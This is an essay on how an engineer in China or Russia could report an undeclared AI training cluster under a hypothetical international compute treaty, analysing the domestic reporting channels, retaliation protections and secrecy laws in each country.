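# Reporting AI treaty violations to domestic authorities in China and Russia

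## The choice between reporting at home and reporting abroad

An international AI treaty would limit what its members may build or run. It would also require them to declare their large computing facilities and let others check the declarations. Inspectors and instruments can do part of that checking. The rest would depend on insiders, such as engineers, contractors and officials, who know of a violation through their work. In China and Russia, as elsewhere, the nearest place for an insider to report a violation is an office of her own state. Whether that office would act on her report or retaliate against her matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to have either country in the treaty.

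In a hypothetical case, an engineer in China or Russia maintains the network that links the AI chips in her company's data centres. The country where she works, the host state, is a treaty member, and its government has declared three of the company's sites. She has spent the spring at a fourth, undeclared site, where several thousand chips have been training a model for months. An international organisation, the treaty body, checks whether members comply. She could report what she knows to any of three places.

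She can use a domestic reporting channel, which is any office, hotline or procedure of her own state that takes reports of wrongdoing. This is the easiest route in practice, because she can write in her own language, stay where she is and do what a loyal citizen is, at least officially, supposed to do. But she has to trust that the official who opens her letter has no tie to her company, understands what an undeclared cluster is and will keep her name from her manager. She also has to accept that she may never learn whether the treaty body heard anything.

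An employee who reports to the treaty body needs a way to reach it without anyone in the host state reading her messages, and the treaty body needs a way to verify her identity. If it then asks to inspect the site she reported, her managers will want to know who could have mentioned it, and few people could have. Her legal position depends on whether the treaty and the host state's own law permit her message. If neither does, she has sent confidential details of a strategic technology to foreigners without legal permission.

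She can also go to a foreign government or the press, which is usually the hardest option. A foreign government may want her information for purposes that have nothing to do with the treaty, and her own state will probably treat her as a spy. Her evidence also becomes less persuasive when it is passed on this way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), classes national intelligence as more adversarial than whistleblower programmes and harder for third parties to verify. A newspaper can make the site public but cannot inspect it. Either way, she has to think about leaving the country before the story breaks, and she may be prevented from doing so. Around the start of December 2026, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, the US government warned of possible restrictions on foreign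 and Chinese workers and executives entering or leaving China. China's commerce ministry called the warning a smear.

### What a treaty would restrict, and why checking it takes people

Most proposals start from computing power, because chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI, are much easier to hide or copy. Baker and colleagues consider only "large-scale" use, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months, so that smaller projects stay free of oversight. Within that range, a treaty might cap the number of operations used to train a model, or it might instead require tests before wide release, for example of how much the model helps someone who wants a weapon of mass destruction. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a cap on training as their main example because the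 size of a training run is sometimes a stand-in for risk, but they do not claim that it is the ideal rule.

Baker and colleagues divide the checking of any rule into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was what its owner claimed, and that there was no undeclared computing. The second task requires accounting for all the work done in known data centres and ruling out hidden ones, including large collections of chips scattered over many places. The engineer's fourth site is hidden, and a device that records the traffic between chips doesn't help in a building the inspectors don't know about.

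Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect states to use satellites and other one-sided methods to see roughly what a rival is doing, such as how much it invests in computing and electricity. These methods can't reliably show in detail what the computers are doing. Baker and colleagues list satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track each chip from the factory onwards rather than search for secret data centres, which they think may be difficult to detect. Their approach requires a complete initial count of chips and a supply chain without smuggling. It also has to account for distributed training, in which many modest sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each, work together on one large run. The chips may also be in another country. WPXI reports that the United States recently tightened its rules against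 Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their models. An inventory of every chip inside China would miss such a run, but the engineers in China who started it would know about it.

Better verification technology may come, but it is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues identify six possible layers of verification. Three rely on hardware, either inside the chips or attached to them, and states could probably get around these until the engineering improves. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes as "relatively simple, precedented, and implementation-ready". An early treaty would therefore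 rely more on human sources than a later one.

Researchers disagree about how far the treaty body could rely on insiders. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, even when the violator is a well-resourced state. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a secret site has a one per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If 20 people know, it is about 18 per cent. Assuming independence overstates these chances, because colleagues who fear the same security department will tend to keep quiet together. The more cautious view seems right for a host state that picks the staff of a secret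 project itself. The calculation also covers only whether somebody reports the site, not whether the report reaches the treaty body.

### What the host state gains from reports that stay at home

One legitimate reason for a government to want the engineer to come to it first is secrecy. An engineer who tells foreign inspectors about an undeclared cluster may also reveal how the network is built, what the model can do and who the customers are. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, in which the openness that proves compliance also seems to make a state less safe. They regard this trade-off as the central political obstacle to some agreements. A domestic office could receive all the details and send the treaty body only the finding.

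Sovereignty is another consideration. Governments like to decide for themselves who investigates and punishes on their territory, and China and Russia are not the only governments that take this view on AI. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump said of AI, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

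Reporting at home also gives the host state a chance to correct the breach before anyone accuses it. The state can switch off the cluster, fine the company, amend the declaration and then tell the other members that the problem is fixed. This may well be quicker than an international inspection. The other members also have some reason to favor domestic reporting, since an engineer who would never dare to report abroad may be willing to report at home.

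But a government with something to hide would give the same reasons. To outsiders, an office that keeps a report confidential while it investigates looks like one that is suppressing the report.

### Unauthorised and state-directed violations

So it matters who is behind the fourth site. A violation is unauthorised if a company or local authority commits it against the central government's wishes, and state-directed if the central government ordered it or knowingly tolerates it.

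Suppose first that the engineer's company hid the site from the ministry to keep up with a competitor, and that the city helped with land and electricity. The central government has then unknowingly signed a false declaration, so it has good reason to be angry and to want her information. Her report can still fail, because the city may intercept it or the company may find out who wrote it, but these are administrative failures that a better-designed channel could reduce. Telling the treaty body remains a separate decision. The government might close the site and say nothing. The other members would then get part of what they want, because the cluster would be gone, but they would not learn that the declaration was false and could not judge how often this happens.

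If the ministry left the site off the list on purpose, the authorities learn only one new thing from her report: that she is willing to talk. Nobody at home will correct the violation, and by using a channel meant to protect insiders, she has identified herself to the people she needed protection from. Only the treaty body, a foreign government or the press can bring the violation to the other members' attention, and those routes put her at most risk.

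This is a problem for anyone who wants verification to rely heavily on domestic channels. Scher and Thiergart name sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to an AI agreement, and Baker and colleagues want methods that work against states determined to conceal a breach. Domestic channels are most useful against a different violator, a company or city that acts without the government's knowledge.

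The engineer may be unable to tell whether a violation is unauthorised or a state project, since companies and ministries both keep secrets and use much the same confidentiality agreements. Let *q* be her estimate of the probability that the violation is unauthorised, *G* the value she places on a report that works, and *L* the loss she expects if she reports a state project to the state. By her own estimates, reporting at home is better than silence only if *qG* is greater than (1 − *q*)*L*. If the loss is ten times the gain, she has to be about 91 per cent sure that the violation is unauthorised, which is difficult for someone who maintains the network.

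Her report can also turn the company's violation into the state's. If the government did not know about the site, it will once her letter reaches the right official, and if the site is still running a few months later, the government is knowingly tolerating it. The other members would learn a lot from that, but only if someone outside the country knows that she wrote.

### How things stand at the end of 2026

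No AI treaty in force has a mechanism for insiders to report violations, and the whistleblower clauses in researchers' draft treaties are not binding. In November, The Straits Times article *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The United States and China have a newer and much more limited arrangement. In September 2026, during trade talks in New York, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held what China's commerce ministry called a first dialogue on AI, according to CCTV News (*中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two leaders did agree on a channel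 for communicating about AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. In *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Rediff presented his account alongside one from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. TechRadar pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

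The dialogue itself is harder to trace. A caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece of 24 November, describes the session as upcoming, and *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, gave the date as the 27th. As of early December, there appears to be no public account of what the session produced, or confirmation that it took place. It may have been postponed, or the two sides may have agreed on little that they wished to announce.

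Even a productive session would have done little for the engineer, because the channel connects governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, described how it would probably work. Each government would first require its major AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then agree on a threshold above which one notifies the other, and technical staff would handle the messages. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, lists the points still to settle: which incidents count, how fast a side must give notice, what it must share and what happens if it fails to. None of this gives employees a contact of their own, so the engineer's information would have to pass through the company that hid the cluster and then through the government that may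 have ordered the company to hide it.

The subject matter also does not fit. VOA's experts gave the examples of an AI agent that breaks into websites and an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A hidden cluster that trains its model without mishap would not be an incident in this sense, even if it plainly breached a treaty. Russia is outside the arrangement. For now, an insider in either country who wants to report at home has only the complaint offices that the state set up for other purposes.

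## What Chinese rules offer a person who reports

If the engineer works in China, no single law sets out where she can report or what protection she would get. According to *Whistleblower protection and reporting channels in China*, a guide by the law firm CMS, China has no whistleblower law and private companies have no duty to set up their own reporting lines. The relevant provisions are spread across party regulations, statutes and ministry rules, which different bodies wrote at different times to deal with different wrongdoers.

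Four kinds of office take reports from the public: petition offices, discipline and supervision bodies, procuratorates, and regulators that pay for tips. Their responsibilities overlap, and they pass letters to one another. Which one investigates depends largely on who did wrong. The discipline bodies deal with an official who abuses his position, while the securities regulator deals with a listed company that misleads investors. If the engineer called the fourth site a false declaration by her company, her letter would go to a different office than if she called it a favour that somebody in the city government did for the company.

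### Petition offices

The petition system (*xinfang*, or "letters and visits") is the easiest of these to enter. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, jointly issued its current rules, the Regulations on Petition Work (信访工作条例), in February 2022. The State Council alone had issued the earlier rules, the *Regulations on Letters and Visits* (2005). Under the 2022 regulations, the local party committee leads petition work in its area, and a deputy secretary-general of the party committee or the government also heads the petition office, so an engineer who writes to the office in her city is in effect writing to the city's leaders.

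Any citizen, company or other organisation may petition by letter, telephone, fax, website or visit, and foreigners may do so on similar terms. A petitioner should normally give a name, an address, the request and the reasons for it. Offices may accept an unsigned letter, but they are required to reply in writing only if the petitioner's name and address are clear.

The petition office mostly sorts letters, registering each one and sending it within 15 days to the authority with the power to deal with it. That authority has another 15 days to tell the petitioner that it has taken the matter on, or five working days to object that it belongs elsewhere. If the letter is an ordinary grievance that no other procedure covers, the authority must finish within 60 days of accepting it, or 90 if the matter is complicated. A petitioner who dislikes the answer has 30 days to ask the next level up for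 a review, and the reviewers have 30 days to reply. The petitioner can do this once more, one level higher, after which offices stop accepting the same complaint. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the process takes about 240 days, so a training run of a few months would be over long before it ended.

These deadlines might not apply to the engineer's report, because they cover only grievances. When a petitioner accuses someone or asks an authority to punish an illegal act, the authority follows the rules for that kind of case, and the petition regulations themselves set no deadline.

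Once a report is being handled as a petition, the person who made it also cannot easily switch to another procedure. In 2024 a petitioner surnamed Cheng, unhappy with a reply from the housing bureau of Sanmenxia, a city in Henan province, asked the city government for administrative reconsideration, the usual appeal against an official decision. The city government refused to take the case and pointed to the two reviews in the petition regulations.

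Her bigger worry is where the letter goes. Petition offices follow the principle that the place where a problem arose should handle it, and that whoever is in charge of a matter is responsible for it. This makes sense for a pension dispute, because the local office has the files. But if the city found the land and electricity for the hidden site, the provincial capital or Beijing may well send a letter about the site back to that same city. The National Public Complaints and Proposals Administration's 2022 measures on first-time petitions repeat the principle and make the office that first handles a petition answerable for it.

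She could try to start at a higher level, but if she goes in person, the regulations allow her to visit only the level with power over the matter or the level above it. The national petition bureau's rules for receiving visitors also direct staff to follow this step-by-step order. Letters and online petitions have no such limit. But if she has already petitioned in the city and the matter is still open there, a higher office must turn her away, so it matters where she petitions first.

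One provision does require local petition offices that receive something major and urgent to report it to the next level and to the national bureau at the same time. Officials who hide or delay such reports face punishment. A matter qualifies if it could cause a stir in society. Clerks could easily apply that test to protests or collapsed buildings, but they are unlikely to see a data centre that has harmed nobody as urgent.

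On paper, the engineer's name is fairly safe. An office may not reveal or pass on an accusation to the person or organisation accused, and staff who do so face discipline or, in serious cases, prosecution. But this rule does not clearly protect a milder letter that, in the regulations' words, "reflects a situation". Offices must also enter every letter, call and visit into an information system in which the case circulates online. The system is meant to let petitioners follow their cases, but it presumably also lets more officials look up who wrote.

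### Discipline and supervision bodies

The Communist Party's discipline commissions and the state's supervisory commissions work as one organisation with two names. On the state side, the National Supervisory Commission dates from 2018, as Caixin's *China's Anti-Graft Agency Promises More Transparency With Caveats* (2026) recounts. Two texts govern how the commissions treat people who report. One is the party's Rules for Discipline and Supervision Bodies on Handling Reports and Accusations (纪检监察机关处理检举控告工作规则), from January 2020. The other is the Supervision Law, whose amended version took effect on 1 June 2025. Zhu and Wei (2024) compare the old and new versions in *Supervision Law (Amendment)*. The legislature gave investigators new powers, such as compelling a suspect to appear, but kept the 2018 wording on accepting reports and on retaliation.

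Anyone may report by post, in person, online or by telephone (the national number is 12388), but the channel only accepts reports about certain people and organisations. The 2020 Rules cover party organisations and party members who break party discipline, and anyone under the Supervision Law who commits an offence connected with their public position, such as bribery, abuse of power or neglect of duty. The law's list includes civil servants, managers of state-owned companies, and managers in public universities and research institutes, but not managers of private companies.

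A local supervisory commission answers to the people's congress that created it and to the commission above it, and the law puts the system under party leadership. The rank of the accused determines which level handles a report. Central bodies deal with officials managed by the Party's central leadership, and provincial bodies deal with those managed by the provincial committee. This gives the engineer an advantage over petitioning, because provincial bodies can handle a complaint about a senior city official from the start.

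The 2020 Rules also cover letters that arrive at the wrong office. If a city commission receives a report that its superiors should handle, its staff must take it straight to the head of the office and send it up within five working days. They may not copy it, take extracts from it or enter it into the shared reporting platform. A complaint about the head of the office goes directly to the level above. These rules would help someone who fears local interception, provided that the staff follow them. More generally, Article 38 of Zhu and Wei's text requires supervisory bodies to accept any report and transfer those that belong elsewhere.

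That duty is weaker if the engineer calls or reports online. Discipline offices refuse matters that belong to courts or other agencies, and reports that name an offence without giving any specifics. They forward misdirected letters, but they only tell callers, visitors and online reporters where else to go. A carefully written letter may therefore serve her better than the hotline.

Once an office takes the report, staff register it and pass it to the department that supervises the accused official. That department can open a preliminary check, keep the report on file, close it, or ask the official to explain himself in a conversation or by letter. Asking for an explanation resolves minor complaints with little work. But the official then learns that somebody has complained, and if the complaint concerns a site that only a few people know about, he can guess who it was.

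The deadlines depend on whether the person reports under her real name. A real-name report must include her true name and a way to contact her, and the office may call or meet her to check. The report then gets priority. Staff must tell her within 15 working days whether they have accepted it, and give her the result within 15 working days of finishing the case. The time in between is limited only when a higher office hands the case down and demands an answer. The limit is then normally three months, which can be extended by another three and, in special cases, further.

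Anonymous reports are also allowed, and the office has to process them if the subject qualifies. Staff may examine the handwriting or trace the internet address only if they suspect a false accusation and a commission at city level or above approves. A reporter's anonymity therefore depends on whether the office believes her. Officials who have never handled a case about chips may find a technically complicated letter about them more suspicious than an ordinary report of bribery.

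The 2020 Rules require staff to keep the content of a signed report and its author's name, workplace and address strictly confidential, and to check the facts without exposing the author. Much depends on who the staff are, because universities and state-owned companies have their own discipline offices, which follow the same rules. At 上海交通大学医学院, the medical school of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the discipline office verifies who wrote a signed letter within 15 working days and keeps the original with its envelope. An engineer at a state-owned company might find that the nearest office competent to hear her complaint is in her own building.

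The 2020 Rules require a person who reports to keep the result confidential when the discipline office tells her what it is. If the office confirms that the cluster existed and says it has punished the official responsible, the treaty body would very much want to know, but she may not pass this on.

Since March 2026 the supervisory bodies have had to publish more about themselves, including their structure, procedures and certain case details. This could help an insider find the right office, but it does not help outsiders learn about a particular report.

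### The procuratorate

The procuratorate, China's prosecution service, takes reports on its own line, 12309. In 2016 it joined the police and finance ministries in issuing what look like the most concrete protections in any of these texts, for people who report crimes that officials commit in office. According to Xinhua's *China regulates to protect whistleblowers on official crimes* (2016), only designated staff may hear such reports, and they must store the information on password-protected computers. Telephone and online reports may come in only through designated lines and sites.

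The 2016 rules also define retaliation broadly. In a summary for Conventus Law (2016), lawyers at Baker & McKenzie noted that it now included less overt methods than violence or damage to property. It is also retaliation for an official to have the person who reported dismissed or demoted, or to withhold a permit from her without good reason. The rules also protect close relatives. This matters because an official who has no power over the engineer may have some influence over her husband's job.

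But prosecutors no longer do most of the investigating that these rules assumed they would. The Supervision Law requires courts, prosecutors, police and auditors to send any lead about an official's misconduct to the supervisory commission, which investigates it. If the commission finds a crime, it sends the file to the procuratorate for prosecution. Prosecutors can return the file for further investigation, at most twice and for a month each time, or decline to prosecute if the procuratorate one level up agrees. So if the engineer rings 12309 about a city official, the supervisory commission should end up investigating, just as if she had rung 12388.

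This also makes the 2016 protections harder to rely on. The supervisory commissions did not exist when the three bodies wrote them, and the Supervision Law bans retaliation without defining it. An investigator today could reasonably borrow the 2016 definition, but the law does not require him to. The procuratorate may be more useful to the engineer later, when her complaint is about how the police or a court has treated her.

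### Paid tips

Some regulators go further than accepting reports and pay for them. The sums vary a good deal.

| Subject of the report | Reward | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Securities and futures violations | Up to 1 million yuan | Caixin |
| Crimes by officials in office | Up to 200,000 yuan; 200,000 to 500,000 for significant contributions; more with the approval of the Supreme People's Procuratorate | Conventus Law |
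| Economic crimes, including commercial bribery, reported to the police | 500 to 50,000 yuan | Conventus Law |
| Commercial bribery, reported to some local market authorities | 300 to 300,000 yuan | Conventus Law |

The figures date from 2016, except those for securities. In January 2026 the China Securities Regulatory Commission and the finance ministry raised the maximum reward for reporting securities violations to 1 million yuan, or about $143,000, as Caixin's *China Raises Whistleblower Rewards for Securities Violations to 1 Million Yuan* (2026) reported.

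In its draft of September 2025, the regulator proposed to pay 3 per cent of the fines and confiscated gains in a case, up from 1 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Market Regulator to Triple Rewards to Lure Whistleblowers* (2025). The limit for a major violation would rise from 100,000 to 500,000 yuan. The full 1 million yuan would be for cases with nationwide impact or exceptionally large sums, and for reports from insiders. So the regulator recognises that insiders know things others do not, and is willing to pay more for that information.

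In its explanatory notes on the draft, the regulator also proposed raising the minimum fines and confiscations for a case to qualify for a reward from 100,000 yuan to 1 million. The smallest qualifying case would then earn a reporter 30,000 yuan, and a reward of 1 million yuan would require penalties of about 33 million. The notes also mention anonymous whistleblowers who later supply the missing information, apparently to let them qualify. The regulator renamed the scheme to include the Chinese word for "whistleblower" (*chuishaoren*), partly to honour people who speak up and partly to match foreign practice.

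The amounts remain small next to American ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission must pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties in cases worth over $1 million (*Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). Its awards start at around $100,000 in total, not far below the most a Chinese reporter can hope to receive. A well-paid AI engineer would be unlikely to risk her career for the Chinese sum, although a poorly paid contractor might.

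The conditions for a reward matter more than the amount. Those in Beijing's 2016 measures on rewards for food and drug reports are fairly typical. The violation must have happened in the city, and the reporter must name the wrongdoer and give facts and evidence that the authorities did not already have. The authorities must then confirm the report, and the case must end in a formal penalty. Under conditions like these, a reporter would get nothing if officials quietly told the company to switch off the cluster instead of imposing a formal penalty.

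Some schemes have stricter deadlines than those for petitions. 中国人民银行 (2016), the central bank, lets an industry association handle tips about payment services. The association has 30 working days to investigate, or 60 at most, and must tell the reporter the result within another ten. It must not warn the company she has reported, or disclose her identity without her consent. An employee of a payment company might still not trust an association of payment companies with her name.

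Work-safety and state-security authorities also reward people for reports. Safety inspectors would have little interest in a training run unless the building was dangerous. State-security rewards could work against the engineer, because a colleague who notices her sending a message abroad may be able to report her for money.

### Retaliation by officials and by employers

Article 41 of China's Constitution gives citizens the right to report misconduct by state bodies and their staff, and forbids anyone to retaliate against them for doing so. The Criminal Law partly enforces this ban. Under Article 254, an official who abuses his power to retaliate against a person who has made a report can go to prison for up to seven years.

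Both articles are about officials, which limits their use to the engineer. The Constitution protects people who report on the state, but she may want to report on a company. The person most likely to retaliate against her is her manager, and Article 254 punishes only staff of state bodies. A manager at a private company does not commit this crime by dismissing her. Read strictly, the article may not cover the head of a state-owned company either, since a company is not a state body. Article 255 does apply to company leaders, but it protects only accountants and statisticians who refuse to break the rules on accounts and statistics, not engineers.

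The other texts also leave gaps in a reporter's protection from a private employer. The 2022 petition regulations forbid any organisation or individual to retaliate against a petitioner, but the punishment clause applies to the bodies that fall under the regulations and their staff. These include party and government offices and state-owned companies, but not private companies. The Supervision Law punishes retaliation by a person under supervision. The 2020 Rules let a reporter ask for protection if someone threatens her safety or property or that of her close relatives, but they do not mention her job.

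Article 72 of the Supervision Law could reach further. It also lets the authorities deal with a person who stops others from reporting or giving evidence, and it does not limit this to officials. A manager who confiscates an employee's laptop to keep her from writing to the supervisory commission might fall under it. If he waits until she has sent the letter and then dismisses her, the article seems unlikely to help her.

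Two law firms seem to disagree on whether labour law fills the gap. Baker & McKenzie wrote in 2016 that Chinese labour law specifically prohibits retaliation against whistleblowers, and cited a regulation on labour inspection under which an employer who retaliates must correct the violation and may face penalties. CMS finds no statutory protection in labour law against dismissal for whistleblowing. Both can be right if the regulation protects only people who complain to labour inspectors about things like unpaid wages, as one would expect of a regulation on labour inspection. In that case CMS describes the engineer's situation more accurately. She could still sue for unfair dismissal like anyone else, but the company would probably say that it dismissed her for breaking her confidentiality agreement, and she may well have broken it.

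So a private employee has the least protection from her employer, who has the most power over her. In our hypothetical case, a city official who asks the company to dismiss her may have committed a crime, but if the company dismisses her on its own initiative, it may face only a labour dispute.

### False accusation and secrecy

The rules that protect reporters also allow punishment for false accusations. Article 73 of the Supervision Law covers both officials who retaliate and reporters who fabricate facts to frame someone. A petitioner who invents or distorts facts to frame someone can face police penalties, or prosecution if the conduct amounts to a crime. Framing a person is an offence under Article 243 of the Criminal Law.

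The 2020 Rules separate lies from mistakes. False accusation means making up facts or forging material to damage someone, and only a party committee or discipline body at city level or above can approve such a finding. Staff may "educate" a reporter who was honestly wrong, which could be unpleasant but is not a punishment. If the engineer mistakes a legitimate test cluster for a hidden one, she should be safe under this rule.

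She could be at risk because the subject is technical and her opponent is powerful. The company might produce a certificate that the site was a storage depot, and the officials who check it might be unable to tell chips from ordinary servers. They may then decide that her network records are forgeries. If the office considers her claim malicious, repeating it after a clear official finding is grounds for a heavier penalty under the 2020 Rules. The requirement for city-level approval would protect her less if the city itself had an interest in the site.

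The other danger is that she reveals secrets, and this again depends on who is behind the site. If the company hid the cluster from the state, her information is mostly a trade secret. Supervisory staff must keep trade secrets they learn in an investigation confidential, so telling them should do her little legal harm. If the cluster belongs to a state project, its location and purpose may be state secrets. The State Secrets Law forbids people to send these by ordinary post or over the open internet. Most people contact complaint offices in these ways, so she could break the law even if she reports to the right authority.

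The 2024 revision of that law added a vaguer category, "work secrets", which covers information that an office learns or produces in its work and that is not a state secret but could do harm if leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* points out that the category mainly concerns government staff but has made the boundary less clear. An official in the ministry that receives AI declarations would have to consider it before writing to anybody, though a private engineer probably would not.

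Reporting becomes much more dangerous once a foreigner is involved. CMS finds no statute that expressly forbids employees to reveal misconduct outside the company, so long as they do not infringe anyone's rights. That may be enough for somebody who wants to expose a dirty restaurant kitchen, but the Counter-Espionage Law matters more for somebody who knows the layout of an AI cluster. The amended law protects a wider range of materials and leaves "national security" undefined, according to CECC (2024), a US government commission that monitors human rights in China and is usually critical of Beijing. The authorities can also bar Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they consider those citizens a threat to national security. The engineer therefore has a fairly strong legal reason to try a domestic office before the treaty body, even if she doubts that the office will do anything.

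### Where an undeclared training run would fit

None of the four channels has a category for AI treaty violations, but a report can sometimes fit a category meant for something else.

A petition office would accept the engineer's letter, since it accepts almost any letter. It would then have to find an authority with the power to act, and at present no authority is responsible for punishing a company that leaves a site off a treaty declaration. If China joined a treaty, it would presumably name a responsible ministry and set penalties for false declarations. Her letter would then count as a request to punish an illegal act, and the ministry would have to act on it or answer her under its own rules. Until then, the letter would most likely go to the city.

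Discipline bodies are a better fit if she can name an official. The city official who helped with the site may have abused his power if he knew the company was hiding it, or neglected his duty if he never asked. If the company is state-owned, the Supervision Law also covers its managers. She can even report the manager of a private company if he is a Party member, because the 2020 Rules let anyone report a Party member for breaching Party discipline.

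Higher discipline offices can also hand a case down, with the three-month deadline, when a report shows a clear breach of the rules in how people carry out the Central Committee's decisions. An unauthorised violation, such as a city helping a company evade a treaty that the central leadership has approved, comes close to that description. The category does not suit a state-directed violation, because the official did what the central government wanted.

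Reporting in this way shifts attention from the treaty violation to the official's conduct. Investigators would want to know what the official did, whom he met and whether he took money. They could complete a competent investigation without recording how many chips were in the building or what model those chips had trained, the facts other treaty members would need.

The remaining options mostly depend on whether the company also broke some other rule. If it is listed on a stock exchange and hid the cost of the site from its investors, she could report it to the securities regulator and might earn a reward. The regulator would pursue the misleading accounts. If the training run needed an ethics review and the company forged the approval, the science authorities' 2022 rules on investigating research misconduct would apply, because they list forged ethics approvals along with plagiarism and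 invented data. They also tell companies and universities not to shield people who commit misconduct. Failing to declare a training run is not on the list, although the list ends with a catch-all for other misconduct. Newer provisions on violations in science and technology activities, which appear in a March 2026 newsletter of the Institute of Physics in Beijing, have a title broad enough to cover more than academic fraud.

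Chinese law has one model for connecting domestic reports to a treaty. Under the Supervision Law, the National Supervisory Commission organises China's implementation of international anti-corruption treaties and, together with other bodies, exchanges information with foreign states and international organisations. The commission also takes reports from Chinese citizens, so a similar arrangement for computing would have a precedent. But the existing arrangement covers only corruption. If the engineer's letter led to a finding about undeclared chips, nothing in the petition regulations, the 2020 Rules or the Supervision Law would oblige anyone to tell the treaty body, and she would have to keep the discipline office's answer to herself.

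## What Russian rules offer a person who reports

An engineer working in Russia who reported a violation would find most of her rights in one general law, the 2006 law on citizens' appeals (59-FZ). It replaced a 1968 Soviet decree and kept the decree's three kinds of appeal: proposals, statements and complaints. Citizens can send these to any state body, municipality or official, and to institutions that carry out public functions. Foreigners have much the same rights. The law does not apply where another federal law sets its own procedure, as the Code of Criminal Procedure does for reports of crime.

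### What the office owes her

Each office that receives a written appeal must register it within three days. If the matter belongs to another body, the office has seven days after registration to forward the letter and tell the sender where it went. The competent body must deal with the letter within 30 days of registering it. Its head can extend this by up to 30 days in exceptional cases, or when the office has requested documents from another body, and must tell the sender about the delay. A letter that first goes to the wrong office and then gets the full extension therefore takes about 73 days, plus time in the post. That is quick enough to catch a training run that lasts several months, but it doesn't include time for challenging the answer.

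By the end of this time, the office must give her a written answer on the merits. Meanwhile, she can submit more documents, and can look at the file if it contains no secrets and doing so does not affect other people's rights. If she dislikes the answer, she can challenge it before a higher authority or in court. She cannot force a site visit, because the law leaves that decision to the office. If several replies have already dealt with her question and she has nothing new to add, the head of the office may end the correspondence, so new evidence, such as another photograph of the loading bay, would help her more than repeating her complaint.

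Lawmakers have sped up the handling of letters on one subject, breaches of migration law. These letters must reach the regional police and the governor within five days, and the governor then has 20 days instead of 30 to deal with them. If Russia joined an AI treaty, parliament could do the same for letters about undeclared computing and could name the ministry that should receive them.

### Two prohibitions and their wording

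Article 8 of the law forbids an office from sending a complaint to the body or official whose decision or conduct it challenges. If that leaves no competent body, the office must return the complaint and explain how to go to court. On paper, this rule is clearly better than the Chinese principle that problems should be handled where they arose. Article 6 forbids anyone from persecuting a citizen for making an appeal.

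How both articles apply depends on what kind of letter the engineer writes. Under the law, a complaint asks the state to restore or protect somebody's rights, freedoms or legitimate interests. A report that somebody has broken the law is a statement. An undeclared cluster breaches a treaty, but it is hard to say whose rights it violates, so her letter is probably a statement. Article 8 mentions only complaints, so an official who reads it strictly could send her letter to the city that provided the land. She would do better to complain expressly about the city's decision and explain whose interests it harmed, perhaps those of residents who share the power supply.

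Article 6 has a similar gap. It protects people from persecution for criticising state bodies or officials, or for defending their own or others' rights. A letter that accuses only a private company fits neither description well, though a generous court might interpret the article broadly enough to cover it. Even then, the law does not define persecution or set a penalty for it, and refers only to liability under other legislation. As in China, the law protects a person who reports an official more clearly than one who reports her employer.

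Even a properly handled complaint could alert city officials. The investigating office can ask other state bodies for documents, which they have 15 days to supply. If it asks the city for the file on one industrial plot, officials there will probably guess that someone has complained about it.

### Signed and anonymous letters

The engineer has to sign her letter and give her full name and a postal address. If she goes in person, she has to show an identity document. Since 30 March 2025, Law 547-FZ (2024) has required anyone sending an appeal electronically to use the state services portal, or another official system or website that confirms the sender's identity. An ordinary email to a ministry no longer seems to fit the definition of an appeal. The same amendments let the police, the security service, foreign intelligence and the state protection service set their own procedures for electronic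 appeals, with the stated purpose of keeping citizens safe. Whether this makes appeals more or less confidential depends on the orders these services write.

Offices may not disclose a letter's contents, or facts about the sender's private life, without her consent. However, forwarding the letter to the competent body does not count as disclosure, and if several bodies share responsibility, each gets a copy. Four or five offices could therefore hold her name without breaking the rule.

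Shvets, Maximenko and Klutchareva, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, wrote in 2017 that Russian law does not protect a whistleblower's identity. That seems too broad for a letter to a ministry, given the rule on disclosure. It seems right for an employee who reports to her own private employer, because the law on appeals does not apply there.

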